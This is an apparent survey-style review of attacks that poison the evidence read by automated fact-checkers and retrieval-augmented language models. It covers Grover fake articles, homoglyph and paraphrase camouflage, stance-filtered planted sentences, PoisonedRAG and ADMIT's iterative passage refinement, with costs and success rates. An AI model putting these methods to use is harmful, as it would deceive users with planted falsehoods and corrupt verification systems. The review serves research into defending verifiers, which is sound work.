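In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later tested claims that people do argue about. They took 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had judged, and collected 16,331 Reddit documents about them. Eight language models judged the statements with and without these documents. All eight did worse with them, although their instructions warned that the documents might be wrong. With five documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% to 68.6% and DeepSeek R1 from 70.0% to 57.8%, while o4-mini lost only half a point. Newer models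 have since replaced all eight.

Seven of the eight models lost less than eight points. Ordinary arguments on Reddit therefore did more harm than news about wrestling, but far less than Grover's articles did to CorefBERT. When Zeng and colleagues supplied only documents that had misled GPT-4, every model got fewer than half of the statements right. However, they had chosen those documents for their effect on a language model and included no reliable source for comparison.

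### Claims without counter-evidence

Planted text did the most harm where the collection contained nothing to contradict it. With all of Grover's text available, CorefBERT lost 34 points on refuted claims and 55 on "not enough information" claims. KGAT lost 30 and 53, and MLA lost 7 and 41. The verifiers retrieved planted sentences at about the same rate for both kinds of claim, so the difference must arise later, when they weigh the evidence. A refuted claim has at least one true sentence against it, which may be among the five sentences selected. For a "not enough information" claim, the planted text is often the only text that addresses the claim. Du and colleagues compare this to a data void.

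Liu and colleagues report the opposite pattern for the modification attack, saying it hurt CorefBERT and MLA more on refuted claims. In the published accuracies, however, both models lost more on the other claims. CorefBERT lost 37 points on refuted claims and 43 on the others, and MLA lost 8 and 38.

Counter-evidence explains at most part of the difference, because some of it remains when the verifiers see only planted text. CorefBERT then got 27% of refuted claims right and 15% of the others, and KGAT got 31% and 15%. Du and colleagues suggest that Grover may have written less convincing articles for refuted claims, or that the language models inside the verifiers may have learned some of the facts during training, which made text contradicting those facts less effective. MLA, by contrast, got 30% and 28%, so it lost nearly all of its advantage on refuted claims without the real evidence.

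The two kinds of error also differ in seriousness. Some "not enough information" claims may be true, so changing the verdict to "supported" is an error under FEVER's rules but does not always endorse a falsehood. Using Grover to generate evidence for these claims is much like fabricating evidence for an unconfirmed rumour, which may well be false.

### Scientific and medical claims

On SciFact, the verifiers search the text of the documents themselves, so Du and colleagues did not have to assume that the fakes would be found. They added 21,963 fabricated documents, with medicalnewstoday.com named as the publisher, to 5,183 real abstracts, or about four fakes for each real one. Grover was poor at imitating science (a passage about diabetes in India includes the figure "-9 145 trillion"), but the verifiers still retrieved the fakes.

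One SciFact score measures whether a system finds the right abstract and labels it correctly. The attack lowered this score from 51.0 to 25.6 for VeriSci, from 58.0 to 37.5 for SciKGAT and from 55.5 to 41.3 for ParagraphJoint. It is less clear how many verdicts the attack reversed, because VeriSci's score for selecting the right sentences, which does not depend on the verdict, fell almost as far, from 47.7 to 27.1. Much of the damage may therefore have come from fakes crowding out real abstracts, which they outnumbered four to one.

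Du and colleagues attacked the verifier released with the COVID-Fact benchmark (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2021), which searches Google for the claim and picks the sentences whose embeddings are closest to it. After they added about ten Grover documents per claim, the verifier's accuracy on 271 refuted claims fell from 83.8% to 69.4%, or about 39 more errors. COVID-Fact has only two verdicts, so each additional error was a false claim that the verifier marked as supported.

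The verifier was clearly worse after the attack, but it was still using some of the real evidence. Du and colleagues point out that always guessing the majority label would get 67.6%, which makes the verifier look as if it were only guessing, but that figure appears to describe the full test set of 271 refuted and 130 supported claims. On the refuted claims alone, always answering "refuted" would get 100%, and a coin toss would get 50%.

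### Could people spot the fakes?

A person checking the verifier's sources may not catch the attack, because machine-written evidence can be hard to recognise. Du and colleagues tested this with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using 1,000 FEVER claims. For each claim, three workers saw five retrieved pieces of evidence, which could come from Grover or Wikipedia, and marked the ones they thought a machine had written. They caught 23.6% of the machine-written pieces (recall). Of the pieces they marked, 48.6% were machine-written (precision) and the rest were from Wikipedia.

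The workers' precision is hard to judge without knowing how much of the sample was machine-written. If the proportion was close to the 62.5% that KGAT's selector retrieved under attack, marking pieces at random would have been more precise than the workers. Wikipedia sentences can seem odd out of context, which may have misled the workers. They also judged who had written the text, not whether it was true. Someone who looked up Starrcade would have found the false date without knowing who wrote the text.

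Software was better at recognising Grover's writing. Zellers and colleagues report that the best existing detectors distinguished its articles from real news with 73% accuracy, and that a detector built from Grover itself reached 92%. But those tests used news articles, and a verifier passes on only a few sentences. Better language models have long since replaced Grover, so its weaknesses are a poor guide to what an attacker could write today.

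### True claims resisted the attack

The main FEVER test left out supported claims because Du and colleagues could not find a way to attack them. To make a verifier reject a true claim, Grover must be given a headline that contradicts it. The researchers first generated such headlines automatically by replacing the most important word in the claim, but the results often made no sense, as when "Harry Potter" became "Harry bee". After they added the articles Grover generated from these headlines to the evidence, KGAT's accuracy on supported claims rose from 86.2% to 87.5%.

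They then wrote contradicting headlines by hand for 100 true claims, and accuracy rose from 92% to 93%. The better headlines did not help because Grover did not reliably follow them. When told that the blues singer Bessie Smith could not sing, it produced an article in which she was due to perform at a football game. Du and colleagues suggest that Grover had learned facts about its subjects during training and repeated them despite the headline. Language models of the time also handled negation badly, and many simple claims, such as "Girl is an album", are hard to contradict without it.

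This failure probably reflects Grover's limits more than the verifiers' strength, since the verifiers faced little false evidence. An attacker trying to discredit one true statement could write the articles by hand. Abdelnabi and Fritz had more success against true claims by altering the supporting evidence.

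## Hiding true evidence and planting false evidence

The attacks by Du and colleagues left the true evidence in the collection. In work presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, Abdelnabi and Fritz also studied attackers who alter the true evidence. Such attackers can make a verifier fail without writing anything false.

Abdelnabi and Fritz illustrate this in their conference slides with the claim that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the TV show *Weekly Idol*. The true evidence names the hosts as the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn, so the verdict should be "refuted". An attacker could camouflage this evidence by rewriting it to mention only "a comedian and a rapper". The new sentence is still true but no longer refutes the claim, so the verdict changes to "not enough information". Alternatively, the attacker could plant a sentence that names Yoo Jae Suk as a host, which changes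 the verdict to "supported".

People had already edited Wikipedia by hand in both ways. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite editors who removed incriminating information and political scandals, which has the same purpose as camouflaging. They also cite an unidentified user who proposed changing the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied", which is closer to planting. Abdelnabi and Fritz looked for a "smarter delete" that leaves a normal-looking sentence in place. They did not count plain deletion as an attack because other editors may find it suspicious.

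### What the attacker can change and what it takes

The constraints on attackers depend on where the evidence is. They need editing rights to replace a true sentence, and can otherwise only add new text elsewhere. They may also have to keep most of a sentence's original information when editing a closely watched Wikipedia article, but not when editing a site they own.

The attacks also differ in the software they need (Abdelnabi and Fritz call this the attacker's capabilities). Some need a surrogate retriever, some a surrogate verifier, and most also need a language model to write or edit text. Finally, attackers vary in knowledge, meaning how closely their surrogates match the victim's components and how much of the victim's training data they have.

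Abdelnabi and Fritz mainly attacked KGAT, one of the verifiers that Du and colleagues had attacked. They used FEVER's development set, which has about 6,000 claims for each verdict, and edited or added at most five sentences per claim. In the main experiments, the attacker had access to KGAT's retriever and all of its training data, but never to its entailment check. The surrogate verifier was simpler and compared the claim with one sentence at a time, while KGAT processes five sentences together. The attacker also did not know which sentences FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, and instead attacked the ones that the retriever ranked highest.

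### Camouflaging true evidence

Some camouflage is invisible to readers because it changes only how a computer stores the text. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method. An attacker can replace letters with homoglyphs, which are characters that look the same in most fonts but have different codes, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а". An attacker can also insert control characters that reorder or delete letters when the text is displayed. Language models divide text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a name with one Cyrillic letter can turn into unfamiliar fragments or a placeholder for unknown text. Boucher and colleagues found that a single change of this kind can substantially reduce a vulnerable model's performance.

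Abdelnabi and Fritz used an evolutionary search to decide where to put these characters. It produced many altered versions of a sentence, kept the ones that most reduced the surrogate verifier's confidence in the correct verdict, and altered those again. The search often changed words that mattered to the claim, such as names and main verbs. Because they had more than 90,000 pairs of claims and sentences to process, the researchers ran at most three rounds of the search instead of the ten in the original method. An attacker who ran more rounds might do more damage.

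Attackers can also replace whole words. To find the important ones, the attacker hides each word in turn and measures how far the surrogate's confidence in the correct verdict falls:

$$I_w = o_y(s) - o_y(s_{\setminus w})$$

Here $o_y(s)$ is the surrogate's confidence in the correct verdict $y$ given the full sentence $s$, and $s_{\setminus w}$ is the sentence with word $w$ hidden. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 for the full sentence, 0.40 without "Scotland" and 0.94 without "major". "Scotland" then has an importance of 0.55 and "major" has 0.01, so the attacker replaces "Scotland". A language model suggests replacements that fit the rest of the sentence. In one case, the attack changed "England and Scotland" to "Britain and Ireland" in a sentence about James VI's support for a single parliament. An older method, which took similar words from a fixed list regardless of context, turned a description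 of Ann Richards into "the second daughters governors du Texas".

Word replacement often makes the evidence false or ungrammatical. The omitting paraphrase attack avoids this by looking for a fluent version of the sentence that happens to leave out what the claim needs. A paraphrasing model writes 20 versions of the evidence without seeing the claim. The attacker then keeps the version that the surrogate retriever considers least relevant to the claim:

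$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s_i} R(s_i, c)$$

$R(s_i, c)$ is the retriever's relevance score for version $s_i$ and claim $c$, and "arg min" means the version with the lowest score.

For example, one false claim is that the music producer Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers. The original evidence gives his name as Shane Lee Lindstrom. The chosen paraphrase calls him a hip hop producer from Fort Erie, Ontario, and leaves out his real name. It contains nothing false, and a Wikipedia editor might accept it as a reasonable shortening. The method fails when every paraphrase keeps the important fact. For a claim about which company released the film *Soul Food*, the best of the 20 paraphrases still named the company.

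In a more drastic variant, a language model wrote new sentences using the old evidence as a prompt, and the attacker again kept the least relevant one. This is closer to deleting the evidence. For example, a sentence about Damon Albarn's upbringing and his band Blur became an invented story about his first exposure to music.

The table shows how the attacks affected KGAT's accuracy (in percent) when altered sentences replaced the originals. The last column shows how many of the altered sentences KGAT's retriever still returned.

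| Change to the evidence | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Still retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 71.2 | |
| Similar words from a fixed list | 68.9 | 65.4 | 42.1 |
| Words chosen to fit the context | 50.7 | 59.7 | 30.3 |
| Omitting paraphrase | 51.0 | 54.3 | 54.4 |
| Up to 5 homoglyphs, aimed at the verifier | 39.6 | 50.3 | 55.2 |
| New sentence on a related topic | 29.9 | 46.8 | 30.9 |
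| Up to 12 homoglyphs, aimed at the retriever | 25.9 | 42.6 | 16.5 |

Five invisible changes per sentence cut accuracy on supported claims by more than half. KGAT's retriever still returned 55% of the altered sentences, so many of the errors probably arose at the entailment check, which received the right sentence but could not recognize its key words. Of the verdicts that changed, 83.6% became "not enough information", so camouflaging seldom reverses a verdict.

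The same attack lowered KGAT's score by 21 points on refuted claims and 49 points on supported claims. One possible reason for the difference is that FEVER's false claims often contain telltale wording, which earlier tests had shown using verifiers that saw only the claim. KGAT may have kept answering "refuted" for some claims because of how they were phrased, even after it lost the evidence against them.

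The last row of the table comes from a version of the homoglyph attack that lowers the surrogate retriever's score instead of the verifier's confidence. With five changes per sentence it was fairly weak, leaving accuracy at 62.3% on supported claims and 60.5% on refuted ones. The retriever gives some weight to any word that the claim and evidence share, including words like "is" and "on", so the attack used some of its five changes on them. With twelve changes it could also cover the important words. When Abdelnabi and Fritz gave both versions twelve changes and tested them on CorefBERT, the version aimed at the retriever reduced accuracy on supported claims to 26.6%, compared with 33.6% for the version aimed at the verifier. An attacker therefore does not need a surrogate verifier to hide evidence this way.

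Homoglyph attacks transfer less well to a victim model with a different vocabulary. The researchers tested a version of KGAT built on RoBERTa, a language model that splits text differently from the attacker's BERT surrogate. Before the attacks, it classified 91.5% of supported claims correctly. Five homoglyphs per sentence reduced this to 60.6%, and paraphrases that left out facts reduced it to 56.8%. Paraphrasing is probably also the more lasting threat, because software can search for unusual characters and sometimes recover the original text, but it cannot recover a fact missing from the evidence.

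The two methods also differ for a person who checks the verifier's sources. Homoglyphs leave the fact that refutes the claim readable, whereas a paraphrase that omits this fact leaves a normal sentence that doesn't refute the claim.

Hard-to-notice edits can also make a retriever more likely to return a document. In *The Silent Saboteur*, Song, Liu and colleagues edited documents outside a retriever's top results until the retriever included them. They designed the method for attackers who cannot see the retriever's internals. An attacker could use such edits to promote planted evidence, as long as its content also leads the entailment check to the verdict the attacker wants.

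### Writing evidence for the entailment check

To plant evidence, an attacker needs text that agrees with a false claim. In claim-aligned rewriting, the attacker creates this text by altering the sentence that refutes the claim. The attacker uses a surrogate verifier to identify the 13 most important word pieces in the sentence and blanks them out. T5, a language model for editing text, then fills the blanks using the claim as a guide. For the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, the original evidence calls it a Spanish-language one. T5 wrote "English" instead and kept the information about the network's owner almost unchanged, which makes the false sentence look more credible.

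No dataset pairs false claims with false evidence that supports them, so Abdelnabi and Fritz trained T5 on true claims and their true evidence. They blanked out the important words in the evidence, and T5 learned to restore them using the claim as a guide. As a result, T5 wrote evidence that agreed with the claim it was given, even when the claim was false.

Rewriting works best for refuted claims, which have a relevant sentence to start from. Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to apply to "not enough information" claims. For these, Abdelnabi and Fritz used supporting generation. They trained GPT-2 on pairs of true claims and supporting sentences, then gave it a false or unverified claim and had it write evidence from scratch. Its sentences did not always agree with the claim, especially when the claim involved a negative. For the claim that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing,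 it produced a sentence calling her a writer.

Stance filtering discards such failures automatically. The attacker generates many candidates for one claim, gives each to the surrogate verifier, and keeps the one that it scores as most supportive:

$$\tilde{s}^{*} = \arg\max_{\tilde{s}_i} \; o_{\text{sup}}(\tilde{s}_i, c)$$

Here $\tilde{s}_1, \tilde{s}_2, \ldots$ are the candidates, $c$ is the claim, and $o_{\text{sup}}$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to "supported". These invented scores show how the choice might go for the Telemundo claim:

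| What the candidate sentence does | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps "Spanish-language" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Leaves out the language | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Mentions some programmes in English | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Calls it an English-language network | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The attacker plants the last sentence and discards the others. Nobody has to read the candidates, so the method can cover thousands of claims.

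Filtering greatly helps the attacker because one good candidate is enough. Suppose a language model writes a supportive sentence 10% of the time. If its attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 10% for one attempt but more than 99% for 60, the number Abdelnabi and Fritz used for rewriting. Real attempts at the same claim tend to fail in similar ways, so the actual gain is smaller. The victim model may also classify a sentence differently from the surrogate.

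Without filtering, claim-aligned rewriting lowered KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 51.2%. With filtering, accuracy fell to 38.4%, so the attack overturned nearly half of KGAT's correct verdicts. Only 1.8% of the changed verdicts became "not enough information", and nearly all the rest must have become "supported". For supporting generation, filtering lowered accuracy on refuted claims from 61.2% to 42.0%, and on "not enough information" claims from 60.5% to 32.2%.

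This attack is difficult to stop with an entailment check because the attacker selects evidence using the same kind of check. A more accurate check might even be more vulnerable, because it would more reliably classify the planted sentence as supporting the claim.

An attacker does not need a surrogate verifier here either. Another version of rewriting used a surrogate retriever to select which words to blank out and to keep the candidate most relevant to the claim, on the assumption that the rewriting had already removed the contradiction. KGAT's retriever returned 99.1% of these sentences, and accuracy on refuted claims fell to 43.7%.

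Two rewritten sentences per claim reduced KGAT's accuracy on refuted claims slightly more than Grover's ten fabricated articles, which reduced it to 42.4%. Grover's articles were more effective on "not enough information" claims, where they reduced accuracy to 15.5%. However, Grover had an advantage because it sometimes copied the claim, whereas Abdelnabi and Fritz excluded exact copies from supporting generation.

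### How little access the attacker needs

Camouflaging works only if the attacker can replace the original evidence. When the researchers added the camouflaged sentences to the collection but kept the originals, accuracy on supported claims was 88.3%, almost the same as without an attack, because the retriever can still find an intact sentence no matter how many camouflaged copies are added. When they replaced the originals, accuracy fell to 39.7%.

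Planting does not have this limitation. With unfiltered rewriting, KGAT got 51.2% of refuted claims right when the original evidence remained and 49.2% when the rewritten sentences replaced it. Removing the evidence against a claim lowered accuracy by only two percentage points.

Outside FEVER, planting false evidence is usually much easier than hiding true evidence. An attacker needs only a website to publish a false page, but to hide a widely reported fact, they would have to alter every page where a verifier might find it, including pages on newspaper and government sites. Camouflaging looks more practical in FEVER than it usually would be because FEVER's collection is a single encyclopedia in which many facts appear only once. It remains a realistic threat to obscure facts with a single source and to verifiers that rely on Wikipedia alone.

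Attackers also do not need to change much text. The homoglyph attack lowered average accuracy across supported and refuted claims to 53.7% when attackers could alter only the sentence that the retriever ranked highest, and to 45.0% when they could alter five. Adding a single rewritten sentence lowered accuracy on refuted claims to 44%. Attackers can use the surrogate retriever to find which sentence is worth changing.

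The attacker's retriever also need not match the victim's closely. The researchers first replaced KGAT's retriever in the attack with a copy trained from a different random starting point, and then with ESIM, an older and weaker type of model. Under the homoglyph attack, KGAT's accuracy on supported claims was 39.6% when the attacker used KGAT's own retriever, 40.6% with the retrained copy and 43.1% with ESIM. Keeping the retriever's design secret would therefore have protected KGAT very little.

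Most of the attacks did nearly as well with a tenth of the training data, with accuracies differing by at most about 3.5 points. Supporting generation did better with less data. KGAT's accuracy on the attacked claims was 25.1% when GPT-2 had been trained on a tenth of the data and 38.1% when it had been trained on all of it. With less training, GPT-2 tended to write simple sentences that repeated the claim, while with more it added details as a real article would. The plain restatements caused KGAT to make more errors, though a person would probably find them less convincing.

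Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested whether rewording the claim before searching would protect a verifier from the attacks. They reused the manipulated evidence but gave KGAT automatic paraphrases of the claims, such as "There is a person named Tilda Swinton who is a vegan" for "Tilda Swinton is a vegan." They kept only the claims, about 70%, for which KGAT gave the same verdict to both wordings without an attack.

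| Attack | Correct verdict | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, reworded claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Supported | 41.1 | 44.8 |
| Invisible characters | Refuted | 51.6 | 46.6 |
| Omitting paraphrase | Supported | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| Omitting paraphrase | Refuted | 56.7 | 53.7 |
| Claim-aligned rewriting | Refuted | 40.5 | 39.1 |
| Supporting generation | Refuted | 44.1 | 41.3 |
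| Supporting generation | Not enough information | 33.8 | 32.9 |

Rewording the claims made little difference. Accuracy recovered by at most 6.7 points, on supported claims whose evidence the attacker had paraphrased, and it fell slightly on refuted claims under every attack. However, the rewording was mild. Each paraphrase had to contain every name in the original claim, and the researchers chose the suitable version that the retriever scored as closest to the original. These rules preserved the claims' meaning, but also most of the words that the attack depended on. The test does not cover verifiers that divide a claim into questions, which may search with quite different words.

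The models trained for these experiments are now obsolete, and attackers no longer need to train their own. In their 2023 slides, Abdelnabi and Fritz showed ChatGPT doing several of the steps on request, including rewriting evidence to support a claim, making evidence vaguer and picking out the keywords to alter. They did not measure how well ChatGPT's edits worked against a verifier, but the examples suggest that the attacks already required much less technical skill.

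### One supporting sentence against several refuting ones

Planted evidence often succeeded even when KGAT also had the true evidence. To find out why, Abdelnabi and Fritz tried the reverse attack, planting evidence against true claims, which Du and colleagues had tried without success. They wrote 150 counterclaims by hand. Some replaced a fact with an incompatible one, such as a different birth year for the director Shane Black. Others negated the claim or stated its opposite, so that "The Cretaceous ended" became "The Cretaceous still exists". The researchers then used GPT-2 to generate evidence for each counterclaim and added it to the true evidence.

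Adding more sentences lowered KGAT's accuracy, but the attack had limited success. Some of the evidence did not contradict the original claim. For example, the counterclaim to "Jack Falahee is a person who acts" was that he is a singer, and he could be both. GPT-2 also mishandled some counterclaims. When prompted for evidence of bad reviews, it generated text about "generally positive reviews".

In other cases the planted evidence did contradict the claim, but KGAT still kept its verdict. For the true claim that *House* is an American medical drama, KGAT retrieved the true evidence sentence along with three planted ones that called the show a sitcom. Its confidence in "supported" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

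The same verifier often changed a correct "refuted" verdict when it was given one false sentence supporting the claim, so this result does not show robustness. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that verifiers look for any agreement with the claim and do not weigh it against contradicting evidence, which would explain both results. In the *House* example, one sentence agreed with the claim and three disagreed, and KGAT predicted "supported". In a planting attack on a false claim, one or two sentences agree and the true evidence disagrees, and KGAT often makes the same prediction. Abdelnabi and Fritz point out that the models had never trained on contradictory evidence, so they could not have learned to weigh it.

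The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the *House* example suggests. In another case, four planted sentences call Tim Roth an American actor, while a true one calls him English. KGAT kept its "supported" verdict for the claim that he is English, which is correct because FEVER's rules allow for dual citizenship. In a case about *Soul Food*, one of the three planted sentences concerns a later video release, which a different company could have handled. In two cases, KGAT also seems to have counted the contradicting evidence, but given it less weight than the supporting evidence. Its confidence fell from 0.96 to 0.57 for Tim Roth, and from 0.98 to 0.59 for a claim about which company publishes the comic book character Black Canary.

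KGAT's training data may also have biased it towards "supported". FEVER's training set has about 80,000 supported claims but only 29,000 refuted ones, so a verifier trained on it may learn to predict "supported" when the evidence is unclear. This could produce the same pattern even in a model that compares the evidence on both sides. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one verifier on equal numbers of each verdict and another on examples with contradictory evidence, then repeating the attacks on both.

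Weighing the evidence better would also not be enough to identify the truth. If one sentence calls Telemundo a Spanish-language network and another calls it an English-language one, a verifier with no other information about them has no basis for choosing. It could reasonably report that its sources disagree, but FEVER has no verdict for this. The closest is "not enough information", which KGAT hardly ever returned. It instead labelled the false claim as supported, the worst of the three possible verdicts.

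### Conflicting evidence and language models

Language models used as verifiers have not learned the task from FEVER, but they also have trouble when sources disagree. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this with real web pages in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They turned 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged clearly true or false into yes-or-no questions, searched Google for each question and kept the first ten pages. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, or about 19%, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of these.

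One of the claims is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football because of President Macron's remarks about Islamist terrorism. The search returned a BBC page and a page from Mehr, an Iranian news agency, that contradicted each other on this claim. Such conflicts arise even without an attack, so an attacker who plants a false page adds to disagreements that a verifier already has to settle.

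Ge and colleagues tried several ways of using the retrieved passages. In one, the model read all the passages together and answered directly, while in others it reasoned step by step or was first told to filter out misleading passages. They also had the model answer separately for each passage and took a majority vote. They found serious weaknesses in these methods, especially when the conflicting sources differed in credibility. Telling the models about the sources' reputations improved the results.

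With KGAT, one supporting sentence often decided the verdict. A majority vote would prevent this, but Ge and colleagues note that voting fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones, and an attacker can easily publish more pages.

These results show that conflicting evidence remains a problem, but not that language models share KGAT's apparent preference for agreement. A model could also fail because it relies on the wrong source, even if it takes both sides into account. The dataset could help to distinguish these failures because it contains both false claims (486 of 611) and true ones (125). A model that favours agreement should have a higher error rate on the false claims, as long as the evidence is about equally balanced for both kinds. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, because a program that always answered "no" would be right on about 80% of the claims.

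People found the conflicts difficult too. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. Ge and colleagues compared the annotators' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses the reliability of news outlets. Of the misleading sources that the website flagged as unreliable, the annotators rated 69.8% as trustworthy. A planted page on a site that looks like an ordinary news outlet could therefore deceive both the verifier and the person checking its verdict.

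## A few planted passages against language-model verifiers

The verifiers that Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked relied almost entirely on the sentences they retrieved. A verifier built on a large language model can also use what the model learned in training, and it can retrieve text from reputable sources. Either could help it reject a false passage. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much protection these advantages give by planting one to five short passages per claim. Its attack builds on PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack on question-answering systems.

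### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using texts that a retriever has found. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". To produce that answer, a planted text must rank among the $k$ texts the retriever returns (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the false answer when given the text (the generation condition).

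These conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is very easy to retrieve, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text $P$ by joining two parts:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

The second part, $I$, meets the generation condition. The attacker has a language model write about 30 words supporting the false answer, then asks a model the question with only those words as evidence. If the model gives a different answer, the attacker generates a new version. This took about two attempts on average. The first part, $S$, gets the text retrieved. An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question itself as $S$, because no other text is as similar to the question.

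Both parts mattered on Natural Questions, a benchmark with about 2.7 million Wikipedia texts. The researchers planted five texts per question, and the language model read the top five results. Copies of the question alone filled all five results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false information alone succeeded for only 69% of questions because the retriever found about half of those texts. Together, the two parts succeeded for 97%. On another benchmark, HotpotQA, the false information alone succeeded for every question, so an attacker does not always need to include the copied question.

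### Why fact-checking should be harder to attack

In the test with the 97% success rate, an average of 4.8 of the five texts given to the model were planted. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested PoisonedRAG with one planted text per question, and the attack succeeded on only 30% to 46% of questions from Natural Questions, depending on the model. The later test used other models and a far smaller collection, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of PoisonedRAG's original success probably came from outnumbering the true texts.

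Wu and colleagues object to this assumption, and also to the assumptions that the system has no reliable evidence to retrieve and never has to justify its answer. A fact-checker typically retrieves news reports, medical sources or earlier fact-checks, and it has to explain its verdict. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, add that the attacker needs one specific wrong verdict, so confusing the verifier is not enough. PoisonedRAG also aims for one chosen answer, though, so the presence of reliable evidence against the planted passage seems the more important difference. According to *PURPOSE* (2026), a planted document has to look more reliable than both the true passages and the model's own knowledge, and the attacker does not know in advance what either will contain.

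Qazi and colleagues planted false evidence only among a small classifier's training passages and evaluated the classifier on clean evidence, so their experiment does not show whether planted evidence can pass this test.

### How ADMIT refines a passage

ADMIT's attacker can add up to five passages per claim, each at most 50 words long, but cannot see the victim's retriever or language model. The passages must be readable and contain no instructions to the model. The attacker wants the verifier to reverse its verdict and justify the new one convincingly.

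PoisonedRAG tests a false text on its own, whereas ADMIT tests it alongside evidence for the other side. The attacker first has a language model turn the claim into several search queries, runs them on the web and cuts the results into short passages. It keeps three that oppose the verdict it wants. These stand in for the true evidence that the victim will probably retrieve. An attack model then writes a false passage $p$, and a surrogate verifier $\tilde{f}$ judges the claim $C$ from the opposing passages $R$ and the false passage together. The passage is ready when the surrogate returns the wanted verdict:

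$$\tilde{f}(C, R \cup \{p\}) = V^{\text{target}}$$

If a passage fails, the attack model receives it along with the opposing evidence and the surrogate's verdict, analyzes why it failed, and tries again, up to 50 times. Every few rounds it starts from scratch, because without these restarts it tended to change only a few words of a passage that had already failed.

For the false claim that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, the surrogate rejected the first attempt, a flat denial. Several attempts based on invented reforms and legal arguments also failed. The passage that worked described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but presented The Hague, where the government sits, as the capital in practice. The opposing evidence had already mentioned The Hague's administrative role.

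Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds by giving new weight to something the evidence already makes plausible, rather than by inventing a story, but many of their other examples are plain inventions. For the claim that dogs or cats can spread COVID-19 to humans, the retrieved evidence included guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that animals were not known to play a substantial role. A PoisonedRAG passage that referred vaguely to emerging research did not change GPT-4o's verdict. ADMIT's passage attributed a new finding to the CDC and the World Health Organization, with a recent date, and GPT-4o accepted it and cited it in the justification. An invented update like this gives the verifier a reason to set the true evidence aside, because it appears to be newer and from the same authority.

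The verifiers saw only the text of each passage, so they could not check that attribution. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real fact-checkers also use the publisher and date to judge credibility. Their experiments therefore test whether a verifier can resist text that claims a reputable source, but not whether it would be fooled if it knew where the text came from.

ADMIT puts the attacker's search queries in front of a planted passage to get it retrieved. PoisonedRAG's method of copying the whole question or claim into the passage is easy to detect with a simple text search. With five passages retrieved, adding the queries raised the average share of planted passages that neural retrievers found from 82.4% to 95.7%. The main exception was Contriever, which found only about half of them on a set of health claims. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the typing errors and informal wording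 in those claims.

The attack takes few attempts and costs little. It fooled the surrogate on the first attempt for 41 of 100 FEVER claims, and within five attempts for 65. Each successful passage cost about 1.3 US cents, not counting the attempts on the other 35 claims. The attacker doesn't need a commercial model either. When Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone can download, wrote and tested the passages, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 62% of the time, compared with 61% when GPT-4o wrote and tested them.

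### One passage in a million

Wu and colleagues took 100 claims from each of four benchmarks: FEVER, SciFact, Climate-FEVER (climate claims) and HealthVer (health claims). In each set, half the claims had a clean verdict of "supported" and half "refuted". An attack counted as successful only if it reversed this verdict. The clean verdict did not have to be correct, so some reversals may have corrected an error. In the example about pets, the guidance denied only a "substantial role" in spreading the virus, which hardly refutes the claim that pets can spread it.

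The paper gives a poisoning rate of 0.93 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in a million, which corresponds to five planted passages in FEVER's collection of 5,416,568. Climate-FEVER uses a collection of the same size, but SciFact's has only 5,183 passages, so five planted ones are about one in a thousand. These rates show how little an attacker has to write, but they are a very poor measure of what the verifier reads. Once the retriever has found the planted passages, their share of the five or ten results matters far more than their share of the collection.

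The table shows the attack success rate against GPT-4o in percent, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Planted passages per claim | 5 passages retrieved | 10 passages retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 38 |
| 2 | 56 | 54 |
| 3 | 64 | 61 |
| 4 | 66 | 64 |
| 5 | 84 | 68 |

The paper's main result, an average success rate of 86% across models, matches the setting with five planted passages and five retrieved. In that setting, an average of 4.5 to 4.9 of the five passages the verifier saw were planted, depending on the benchmark. This is the same advantage that Wu and colleagues criticise in earlier attacks. With ten passages retrieved, about half of them clean, the five short planted texts still reversed an average of 75% of verdicts across models.

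Clean passages helped, but most of the benefit came from the first one. When the attacker planted four passages, a verifier that retrieved five usually had one clean passage left, while one that retrieved ten had six. GPT-4o's verdicts changed at almost the same rate in both cases (66% and 64%). When a fifth planted passage pushed out the last clean one, the rate rose to 84%, and on SciFact it rose from 56% to 95%. The lower-ranked clean passages probably added little because many did not address the claim. Most FEVER claims need only one piece of evidence, so six clean passages may contain only one that contradicts the attacker.

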